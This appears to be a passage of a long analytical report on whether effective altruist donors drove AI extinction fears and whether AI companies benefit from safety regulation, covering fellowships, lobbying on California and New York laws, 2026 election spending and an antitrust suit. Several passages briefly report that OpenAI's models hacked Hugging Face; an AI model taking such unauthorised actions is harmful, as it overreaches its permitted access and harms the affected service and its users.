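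In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or something close to it. So did Richard Blumenthal, a senator who was proposing licences for AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

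Open Philanthropy first ran a fellowship under its own name. Open Philanthropy (2022) recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for that year's cohort. Coefficient Giving's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, which the funder no longer runs, offered recruits training, mentorship and help finding a host office. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit at the centre of Politico's report, offers a similar programme, with salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 according to a notice at Rutgers. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people to work in government, so an office short of technical staff can get an expert for free.

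Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* uses tax filings to list $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. Almost 59% came through four institutions that mostly pass on money for donors the public can't identify. Effective altruists could therefore have provided anywhere from about 40% of this money to nearly all of it.

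Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows may write rules that affect their funders. Horizon replied that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" or screen applicants for ideology, and that host offices decide what fellows do. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows have published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments.

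Lazzaro called the operation covert, but Horizon publishes a list of its fellows. Critics have better evidence for their claim that its influence lasts. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Dozens of such people have very likely had some effect on government. But much of the work reporters have traced to them concerns chip exports to China, which people can want to restrict without believing that AI will kill anyone.

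Politico's other main finding concerned RAND, a think tank that advises the US government. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had long-standing ties to effective altruism and had founded CSET. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023 for work on technology and AI risk. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report on their most powerful models. Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section with that requirement. A RAND spokesperson said the think tank had made initial recommendations for some provisions.

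The following September, Senator Ted Cruz demanded details in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He pointed out that the order contained all six policies a senior RAND official had recommended to Congress. That is good evidence of influence, although the White House may already have agreed with RAND. The letter also contains careless errors. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which it isn't, and described Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic months after he had stepped down.

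VentureBeat interviewed people who doubted that effective altruists had taken over. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, thought their beliefs were "not particularly helpful" but said RAND's mix of people made it a bad place to push an ideology. Mark Beall, once head of AI policy at the Pentagon, said officials there had worked on the risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington". Benjamin Buchanan, who moved from CSET to the White House and helped design the chip export controls, told the Washington Examiner that he answered only to the president and senior staff. The newspaper conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

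If that is what happened, the money determined which people with opinions about AI could afford to spend a year in a senator's office, but it didn't change anyone's mind. Hardly any voters would have known, so the fellowships explain some of the interest in Washington but very little of the worry elsewhere.

### What the sociologists found

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people in AI safety form an "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and found that each helped spread the same ideas. They think FTX's money helped carry these ideas into the mainstream in 2022, and that members' jobs in companies, universities and policy groups will keep them influential. The study shows well how an idea can become normal among people who read and hire each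 other. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine rival groups such as AI ethics researchers, who also have forums, conferences and donors, so the study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed.

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) combines three separate studies, of tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety. The AI study drew on documents and 46 interviews conducted from 2016 to 2021 in the Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, plus 15 more for the article. The researchers found people far less certain than their critics suppose. One donor to malaria charities said expected-value estimates about the far future are "kind of like magic numbers". A researcher at Bostrom's institute hoped the turn to AI was "not the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

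Open Philanthropy's change of mind is useful evidence of who influenced whom. Holden Karnofsky had earlier refused to recommend a grant to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, partly because few people who ought to understand the subject endorsed its work. By 2015 he had changed his mind, and he credited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute's research letter. The staff had also talked informally with researchers and investors who were already raising the alarm. In this case the warning came first and led to the funding. The foundation then paid to spread the warning, so both sides of the argument about who created the alarm can find support in this history.

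Taillandier and colleagues did most of their AI interviews before ChatGPT existed, and they spoke to people inside or near the movement. They can explain how a funder justifies a grant, but they have no data on what the public thought.

Campos and Schiff reach a similar view in a chapter that relies mainly on published sources. Campos also founded SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, so he writes partly as an insider. They call AI safety an elite-led project and contrast it with animal welfare and climate change, which campaigners presented early on as social problems. The founders of AI safety worked through laboratories and boardrooms, and the public mostly ignored them until ChatGPT. They name three events that amplified concern in 2023: Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google, and the pause letter and the extinction statement, both of which nonprofits organised.

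This history does not fit well with one of Weiss-Blatt's charges. She accuses the movement of whipping up panic, but also of hiding its interest in AI for years. In 2015, Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities thought "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". She could be right about both at different times, but much of the early money paid for researchers, and the public campaign is only a few years old.

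### The Stanford Review's chain from a letter to the donors

In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), the most detailed attempt to show that effective altruists had planned the summer's alarm. Wang traced the letter *Pacing the Frontier* back to the movement's donors through very different kinds of connections, and called the effort "premeditated".

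| Link | Evidence | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| The letter and two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | The letter credits both with "organizational support" | Proven coordination, openly stated |
| Guidelight's Page Hedley and effective altruism | An EA Forum account since 2015 and a talk at a 2016 conference | Shared background |
| Hedley and FTX | From 2024 to 2025 he was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's fund | Shared background |
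| Hedley and Coefficient Giving | He advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient | Shared background (the funding is for another organisation) |
| Guidelight's Steven Adler and effective altruism | He worked at an institute whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist | Shared background |
| Adler and Anthropic | He donated to a political fund whose money comes mostly from a group that Anthropic finances | Shared politics |
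| Encode AI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Encode names the fund as a supporter | Funding |

The only proven coordination is between the letter and the two groups it names, and nobody concealed it. For Guidelight, Wang relies on its leaders' careers and political donations, not the group's own funders. The FTX link is especially weak. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so its money reached Longview before Hedley became a director there and well before the letter. Adler's donation is not evidence that anyone paid him. Hedley and Adler had both worked at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation of why they would organise a letter from AI company staff.

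Encode received money from Tallinn, and without it might have had fewer staff. The letter might then have appeared later or with fewer names. But Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign against biased algorithms, so its donors didn't create it to promote fear of extinction.

Wang also notes that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced an AI "kill switch" bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended AI bill the same day. Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's contributors for 2025–26 and first among Obernolte's. Voters should know about this funding link too, but it is to a company rather than to the movement. Wang doesn't show that either man worked with the letter's organisers, and the bills came five days before the letter.

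Wang would need evidence such as a message, budget or draft from before 21 July to prove that somebody planned these events. Nobody in the movement could have scheduled OpenAI's security failure, but organisers responded to it within a week, as one would expect of people with staff, contacts and a cause. Even Goertzel, who sees a publicity campaign behind Jacob Coxon's resignation, writes that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt".

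Wang's method could connect almost anyone in Silicon Valley to warnings of AI doom. Peter Thiel, for example, co-founded the Stanford Review in 1987 and, according to Campos and Schiff, was once the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. By the table's standards, he would count as a founder of both the newspaper and the movement it was investigating.

### Spending by companies and other donors

Effective altruists often answer such charges by saying that industry spends far more. Whether it does depends on which spending is counted. Lazzaro reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. Coefficient Giving's AI fund gave away almost five times as much in 2025.

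The two figures measure different things, though. Most of the grants aren't for lobbying, and the companies' $69 million covered lobbying on taxes, antitrust and every other issue. Horizon's income is a somewhat better comparison, at about $10 million a year, or a seventh of what the companies spent on lobbying. Neither side's total captures all of its influence, since a company whose product is used by hundreds of millions of people, for example, can reach the public without paying a think tank.

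By 2026 the largest sums in AI politics came from the industry itself. The accelerationists' fund, Leading the Future, had over $100 million, and Sacks had started his own political fund after leaving the White House. Anthropic was funding campaigners on the other side. Any advertisement about AI that a voter saw that year probably came from one side of this dispute within the industry.

The sums are modest compared with other philanthropy. ClimateWorks, which tracks climate giving, estimates that donors gave at least $9 billion to the cause in 2023, around 18 times what Weiss-Blatt counted for AI over almost a decade. Older foundations have also given a little to AI risk. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for meetings at which scientists from different countries discuss AI safety. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a former admirer of effective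 altruism, made the serious objection that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, at $5,000 each. The movement's spending also suggests how unusual it was, since hardly any other large donors were willing to fund this work in the 2010s.

### Warnings made before the movement existed

The central ideas are much older than effective altruism. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal Science that if people can't easily interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. Five years later I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better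 machines. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

Writers had therefore discussed loss of control, badly specified goals and self-improvement in print by 1965, when no one could have been doing so to protect an AI company's share price. Yudkowsky's institute also predates the movement. He founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, and it began to focus on the dangers in 2005.

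Yet few people worried much about Turing's prediction during his lifetime or for decades afterwards. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger humanity. His essay attracted attention that soon faded, perhaps because nobody built organisations to keep it in the news. This supports the critics by suggesting that a good argument and a famous author weren't enough to sustain public concern. But AI was also unimpressive in 2000. Funding for AI safety and the abilities of AI both grew rapidly after 2015, so it is hard to tell which made people listen.

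The best evidence that AI's abilities contributed to the alarm comes from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that the latest language models had changed his mind. Bengio gave a similar explanation. He had some ties to the movement. He had signed the 2015 research letter, and the donors to the nonprofit he launched in 2025 include Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, but by then he had been warning in public for two years. Both men were already among the most famous scientists in their field and could have kept their reputations, and in Hinton's case his job, by saying nothing.

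Many less famous researchers agree with them. Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received Open Philanthropy grants, and some respondents had no doubt read Bostrom. Still, it is much easier to believe that a few funders drew public attention to these opinions than that their money produced them across most of a discipline.

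Ordinary people were also worried before the campaigns of 2023. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten human existence. The figure had been 44% in 2015, after Stephen Hawking and Musk had warned about AI but before Open Philanthropy had made it a priority. Science fiction may explain some of this worry, since *The Terminator* reached far more people than EA forums did.

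The effective altruism movement probably did much more to turn worry about AI into proposals than to create the worry. Without the movement, Hinton would probably still have resigned, newspapers would still have put him on their front pages, and many Americans would still have told pollsters they were worried. But fewer researchers would have been ready to explain the danger to a minister or a reporter, fewer congressional staff would have been sympathetic, and there might have been no one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of scientists.

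Even this assumes that AI would have developed in the same way. If the people with EA ties who funded OpenAI or worked there had all focused on fighting malaria instead, ChatGPT might have been released later or been much worse, and the public would have had less to be alarmed about.

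## Whether AI companies gain from the warning

A company can gain from a warning that it neither invented nor paid for. Whether it gains is easier to study than whether its leaders are sincere, because lobbying letters, campaign filings and share prices are public. These records partly support the critics. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023 and then opposed laws that would have bound it. But Anthropic has backed rules that apply to large developers and exempt small ones, and Meta, whose leaders never warned of extinction, has lobbied much as OpenAI did.

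### What capture theory predicts

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Companies have more reason to lobby than their customers do. If a rule moves $600 million a year from 300 million customers to three companies, each customer loses $2 and each company gains $200 million. Hardly anyone will write to a legislator about $2. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Officials could defend the limits as a way to protect roads, but the limits also protected railways, and Stigler found that they tended to be stricter where trucks were a bigger threat to railways.

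Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 why such rules often have idealistic supporters too. Andreessen's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists comes from Yandle, though his version was about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Those laws left bootleggers with no legal competition one day a week. A politician could please both groups while quoting only the Baptists, and the groups did not have to work together.

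Sincere campaigners and self-interested companies who support the same law usually care about different parts of it. In 1977 Congress made new American coal power stations remove sulphur from their smoke even if they burned fairly clean coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Mines in the eastern states, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted to give power stations less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. A simple limit on sulphur emissions would have satisfied the environmentalists but not the mines.

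If extinction warnings serve AI companies in this way, we would expect established companies to favour rules that burden newcomers, resist rules that bind themselves, and make money from public fear. Resistance to binding rules is weak evidence, because most companies resist them whether or not anyone is talking about extinction. It is more useful to ask who would pay for the rules a company supports. If a rule would cost the company more than its rivals, commercial advantage is a poor explanation for its support.

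### OpenAI

Sam Altman gave the critics their best evidence on 16 May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Licensing is a barrier to entry, since newcomers can't compete until officials approve. But six days later, Altman and two colleagues wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. That would have exempted most start-ups, though not one trying to catch up with OpenAI. Congress never passed a licensing law, so OpenAI didn't gain that protection.

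OpenAI's lobbyists were less keen on rules than Altman's testimony suggested. In a 2022 document, which TIME published in June 2023, the company told European officials that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a category that carries heavy duties under the EU's AI Act. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within the week.

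The next test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both resigned from the company, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it based strict standards on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

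In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for federal pre-emption, meaning national rules that override state laws. It proposed that companies get this protection in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. A national standard can be stricter than state laws, but a voluntary one would have suited a company that wanted fewer obligations.

OpenAI's position on regulation changed after its models hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that in August the company wanted California to toughen a safety law it had previously opposed. In September it backed two further California laws that set up a system of registered AI auditors, and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both audit laws. The hack may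 have changed minds at OpenAI, and the company may also have decided that stricter rules were coming and that it should help write them.

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's leaders asked for regulation in general, but its lobbyists resisted most of the specific rules proposed. That fits the prediction that incumbents avoid rules that would bind them. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep out newcomers. SB 1047 would have imposed real costs on anyone trying to train a model as large as OpenAI's, so a company looking for a barrier to entry might have welcomed it.

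### Anthropic

Anthropic was more willing to accept state laws, although it bargained over them. In July 2024 it asked state senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, to limit the state's power to sue before harm occurred and to drop a planned new agency. Wiener made several of these changes. Dario Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he wasn't certain. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic weakened the bill and then gave it only lukewarm support. Still, the amended bill would have bound Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

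In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's more modest replacement, three weeks before Newsom signed it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, in which legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic had done so since 2023, so a law requiring it costs the company little and stops rivals from saving money by skipping the work. This gives Anthropic a modest commercial benefit at the expense of other large companies.

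Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whom David Sacks later accused of fear-mongering, at first criticized New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 he said that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. One of the sponsors replied that it didn't apply to small companies. Clark's complaint was odd if Anthropic was trying to burden start-ups, but concern for small businesses is also a convenient reason for a large company to oppose a bill. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version that December, Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it while asking for a federal law.

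Amodei also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. He preferred a national transparency standard but didn't want to give up state laws before one existed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Critics have a stronger case on chip exports than on any of these bills. Anthropic has campaigned for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. These limits hold back DeepSeek and other Chinese competitors, while American companies can still buy as many chips as they can afford. Amodei gives national security reasons that many officials share, and he may well be right. But his position joins a sincere argument about danger to a rule that handicaps his company's foreign rivals, which is the combination Yandle described.

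### Google, Meta and xAI

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 extinction statement, but Google opposed SB 1047 and in 2025 asked for federal pre-emption. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, and its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, ridiculed the fear behind it. Meta also opposed SB 1047, partly because it worried about liability for what others did with models it gave away. In August 2025 it announced a fund to support California candidates who favoured light regulation.

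In 2024 OpenAI and Google, whose executives had signed the statement, lobbied the same way as Meta, whose chief executive had not. If the executives had signed to obtain helpful regulation, their companies' lobbying should have differed from Meta's. The similarity suggests that executives' public warnings had little influence on their companies' lobbying. The warnings may still be sincere, since a chief executive can be afraid and still employ lobbyists to protect the business, but they are a poor guide to what the company will do.

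Elon Musk broke with the other large developers on SB 1047, calling it "a tough call" and saying that California should probably pass it. The bill would have covered his own company, xAI. xAI was younger than OpenAI and had less experience with this sort of compliance work, so it's hard to see why the bill would have hurt OpenAI more, though Musk may have hoped it would.

### Who has to do what under SB 53

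SB 53 sorts developers by training compute and revenue. A model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching that threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, excluding staff. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

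One hypothetical company has 20 employees and sells a product built on someone else's model. A second has raised a lot of money and trained its own frontier model, but earns only $50 million a year. A third earns $10 billion a year.

| Duty under SB 53 | Builds on another company's model | Trains a frontier model, earns $50 million | Trains a frontier model, earns $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | No | Yes | Yes |
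| Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish, follow and annually review a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from models used internally | No | No | Yes |
| Risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation | No | No | Yes |

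The 20-person company has no duties under SB 53 as long as it only builds on someone else's model. Its position would be less clear if it retrained a very large open-source model, because the law counts the computing power used in both the original training and any later fine-tuning. The company earning $50 million has to publish a short report and tell the state about serious accidents, but the law's fines don't apply to it. SB 53 is therefore poorly suited to protecting incumbents.

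The law could still favour the largest companies indirectly. Suppose its extra duties cost $5 million a year in staff and outside experts. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 1%, or 20 times the share, for one that has just passed $500 million. So the company with the best reason to complain is a fairly successful challenger that has just outgrown the exemption, rather than a start-up.

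Start-ups could also face new demands from customers. A hospital that sees OpenAI publish a safety framework, for example, might ask a small supplier for one too. Investors might worry about what will happen once a start-up crosses the threshold. Legislators can also lower that threshold, and SB 53 includes a warning that smaller developers may need "additional legislation" in future. California's new audit laws may add to start-ups' costs, because from 2029 only registered auditors will be able to carry out certain AI audits, and their fees could be high if few people register. These burdens are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that SB 53 caused a start-up to close or lose a contract.

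Companies can also influence a law after it passes by lobbying the officials who enforce it. Stigler's theory covers both how an industry obtains regulation and how it runs it afterward. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world.

So far, the clearest effect of industry lobbying has been to weaken the laws for everyone. Winshell (2025) explains in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against it. New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to resemble SB 53. According to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators also cut the maximum fines by 90%. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation, which is about an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10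 billion a year, and $3 million for any later one.

The same amendment changed the definition of a large developer from one based on computing power to the $500 million revenue test. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models without publishing a safety framework. For anyone who fears extinction, this is a gap in the law, since a developer's lack of revenue doesn't make its model safer. Incumbents would want the opposite, because the exemption helps rich newcomers compete with them.

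New York kept some stricter rules. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must help pay for the office that supervises them, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). DWT also thinks both states' laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

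### Election spending in 2026

Companies and their executives also showed what they wanted through their election spending. Leading the Future, the network that Andreessen's firm helped to launch, supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) adds that the network set out to punish legislators who pushed state rules. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

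Brockman's donation is hard to explain if safety laws protect OpenAI. He knew the company's finances well, and he spent a large sum of his own money, not OpenAI's, opposing the kind of law that critics say the company wants. A weak federal law could still be useful to OpenAI, but he evidently expected strict state rules to be bad for its business.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), and Amodei gave $1 million of his own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. That restriction limits election spending less than it appears to, because money that covers a group's other costs lets it spend more of its remaining funds on candidates. The Stanford Review's Wang also traced most of the income of one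 Public First election fund to the nonprofit that Anthropic mainly finances.

The networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a New York City seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Lasher also supported a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not. In a post quoted by Encode AI, Dean Ball wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

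Both networks could point to good results in their other primaries. CNBC reported that by July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won and only one had lost. Such figures are misleading, because a fund can improve its record by backing candidates who would win anyway. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's main fund won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

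The AI networks became cautious after New York. Sledge calculates that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage lists, including a Senate seat in South Carolina where it had spent $4.8 million. Public First's Democratic candidates won, but most of its Republicans lost. One of the winners was Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now be able to write federal laws.

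Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, so a fund that backed Democrats was likely to do well whatever it stood for. Its results therefore do not show that voters chose candidates for their views on AI safety. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, concede that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results, although they work for the Center for AI Safety and had reason to claim a victory.

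Totals differ because trackers include different groups. Stan gives $79 million for all AI funds, while Gage gives $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. Some of the groups that want stricter rules have little connection to AI companies. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, draws on technology workers and teachers' unions and wants to make the industry's money a political liability.

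Leading the Future still had more than $20 million at the end of the campaign. Brockman had cancelled a second $25 million donation, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). In October Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

In Stigler's simplest model, an industry agrees on what it wants and its customers barely notice. AI companies disagree, one side's money often cancels the other's, and the public has noticed. Money that buys no victories can still influence legislators if they stay quiet about AI to avoid being targeted as Bores was. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began donating because he feared this would happen.

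### The antitrust waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026 raised a different worry, that companies might use safety as an excuse to stop competing. He wanted the US government to arrange safety talks between the leading companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver" from antitrust law so that they could hold the talks themselves. He also promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the promise.

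A slowdown could be very profitable. Suppose three companies each spend $60 billion a year on new models, mainly because the other two do. If all three agreed to spend $40 billion, each would save $20 billion and none would lose customers to the others. Subscribers would pay the same price for models that improved more slowly. The leading companies would also be more likely to keep their lead, provided newcomers had to slow down too.

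Executives who feared extinction would want much the same agreement as executives who wanted to limit competition, so we can't infer their motive from the request alone. The terms are better evidence. An agreement to stop AI systems from building their successors, verified by inspectors, would be a sensible response to the danger, while one about subscription prices or when to release a new image generator would not. Amodei asked for something closer to the first kind, and he did so in a published essay, though people don't usually set up cartels in public.

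Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of everyone in the country who pays for their chatbots. They argue that the companies agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" and so reduced the value of a subscription, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The subscribers trace the alleged agreement to the July letter in which AI company employees asked for a way to pace development. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

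The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, doesn't think the warning is hype. He said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies were left to control safety through private agreements. He shares Amodei's view of the danger but disagrees with him about who should deal with it.

American antitrust law supports arguments on both sides. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was unsafe. But rivals can legally lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. The subscribers also have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and four executives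 who praise the same idea on the same day might only share an opinion.

Regulators could publish guidance on what rival AI companies may discuss, which would allow safety talks without a formal antitrust exemption. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission did this for cybersecurity, announcing that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Similar guidance for AI could allow companies to warn each other about a dangerous experiment but not to discuss prices.

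Guidance doesn't stop private lawsuits, which is a serious drawback for the companies. Only Congress could fully protect the companies from lawsuits by subscribers like these, but an exemption broad enough to do that might also protect the profitable kind of slowdown. If a slowdown is necessary, it would be safer for the government to order one and decide whom it covers than to let the four largest companies negotiate it.

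### Whether fear attracts investment

There is very little evidence on whether extinction warnings make AI companies more valuable. The ideal test would compare otherwise similar companies, only some of which had warned of extinction, but no such comparison exists. Most leading AI companies were also privately owned for years, so they had no daily share price that could react to a warning.

Nvidia's market value first passed $1 trillion on 30 May 2023, the day the one-sentence extinction statement came out, but the timing was a coincidence and doesn't show that fear sells AI. Nvidia's shares had already jumped by about a quarter the week before, when the company predicted much higher sales, and that forecast is enough to explain the rise.

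Nvidia's shares fell after Amodei called for a slowdown, which suggests that AI companies do not gain from the warning, but this is evidence from only one company on one day. The fall also reflects a proposal to build less, which investors would dislike even if they found the danger itself exciting. The effect of the warning is hard to separate from the effect of the proposal, because people who warn of extinction usually also ask for limits.

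Fear of AI helped Anthropic raise money in its early years. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were all worried about AI before they invested, and Bankman-Fried's companies supplied most of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022. A young company with no product would have found it much harder to raise that money if nobody had believed AI was dangerous. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, was valued at $32 billion by April 2025 and also had nothing to sell. The word "safe" in its name may have attracted investors, but Sutskever's record as a scientist would probably have attracted them anyway.

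Larger investors had more ordinary motives. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, five months after OpenAI attracted a lot of publicity by calling its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. The publicity may have helped. But in an email that June, later made public in a court case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told his bosses that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in AI, a concern about competition rather than extinction. It is only one email, but someone involved in the decision wrote it in private, so it is better evidence than guesses about investors' motives.

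Investors bought a record amount of shares when Anthropic listed in November 2026, only two months after Amodei called for a slowdown and Hubinger warned of extinction. This shows that investors will tolerate a great deal of alarm. They could have been impressed by how powerful the technology sounded, or they could equally have ignored the warnings and looked at Anthropic's sales.

Public hostility is meanwhile hurting the industry. In the November elections, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Most such campaigns are about electricity, water and noise, so extinction warnings explain only part of the opposition. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate influence, told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people despise the building of data centres and AI systems that "say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Such claims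 may help an AI company raise billions of dollars from investors, but it still needs places to build its data centres.

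## Whether extinction talk displaces attention to present harms

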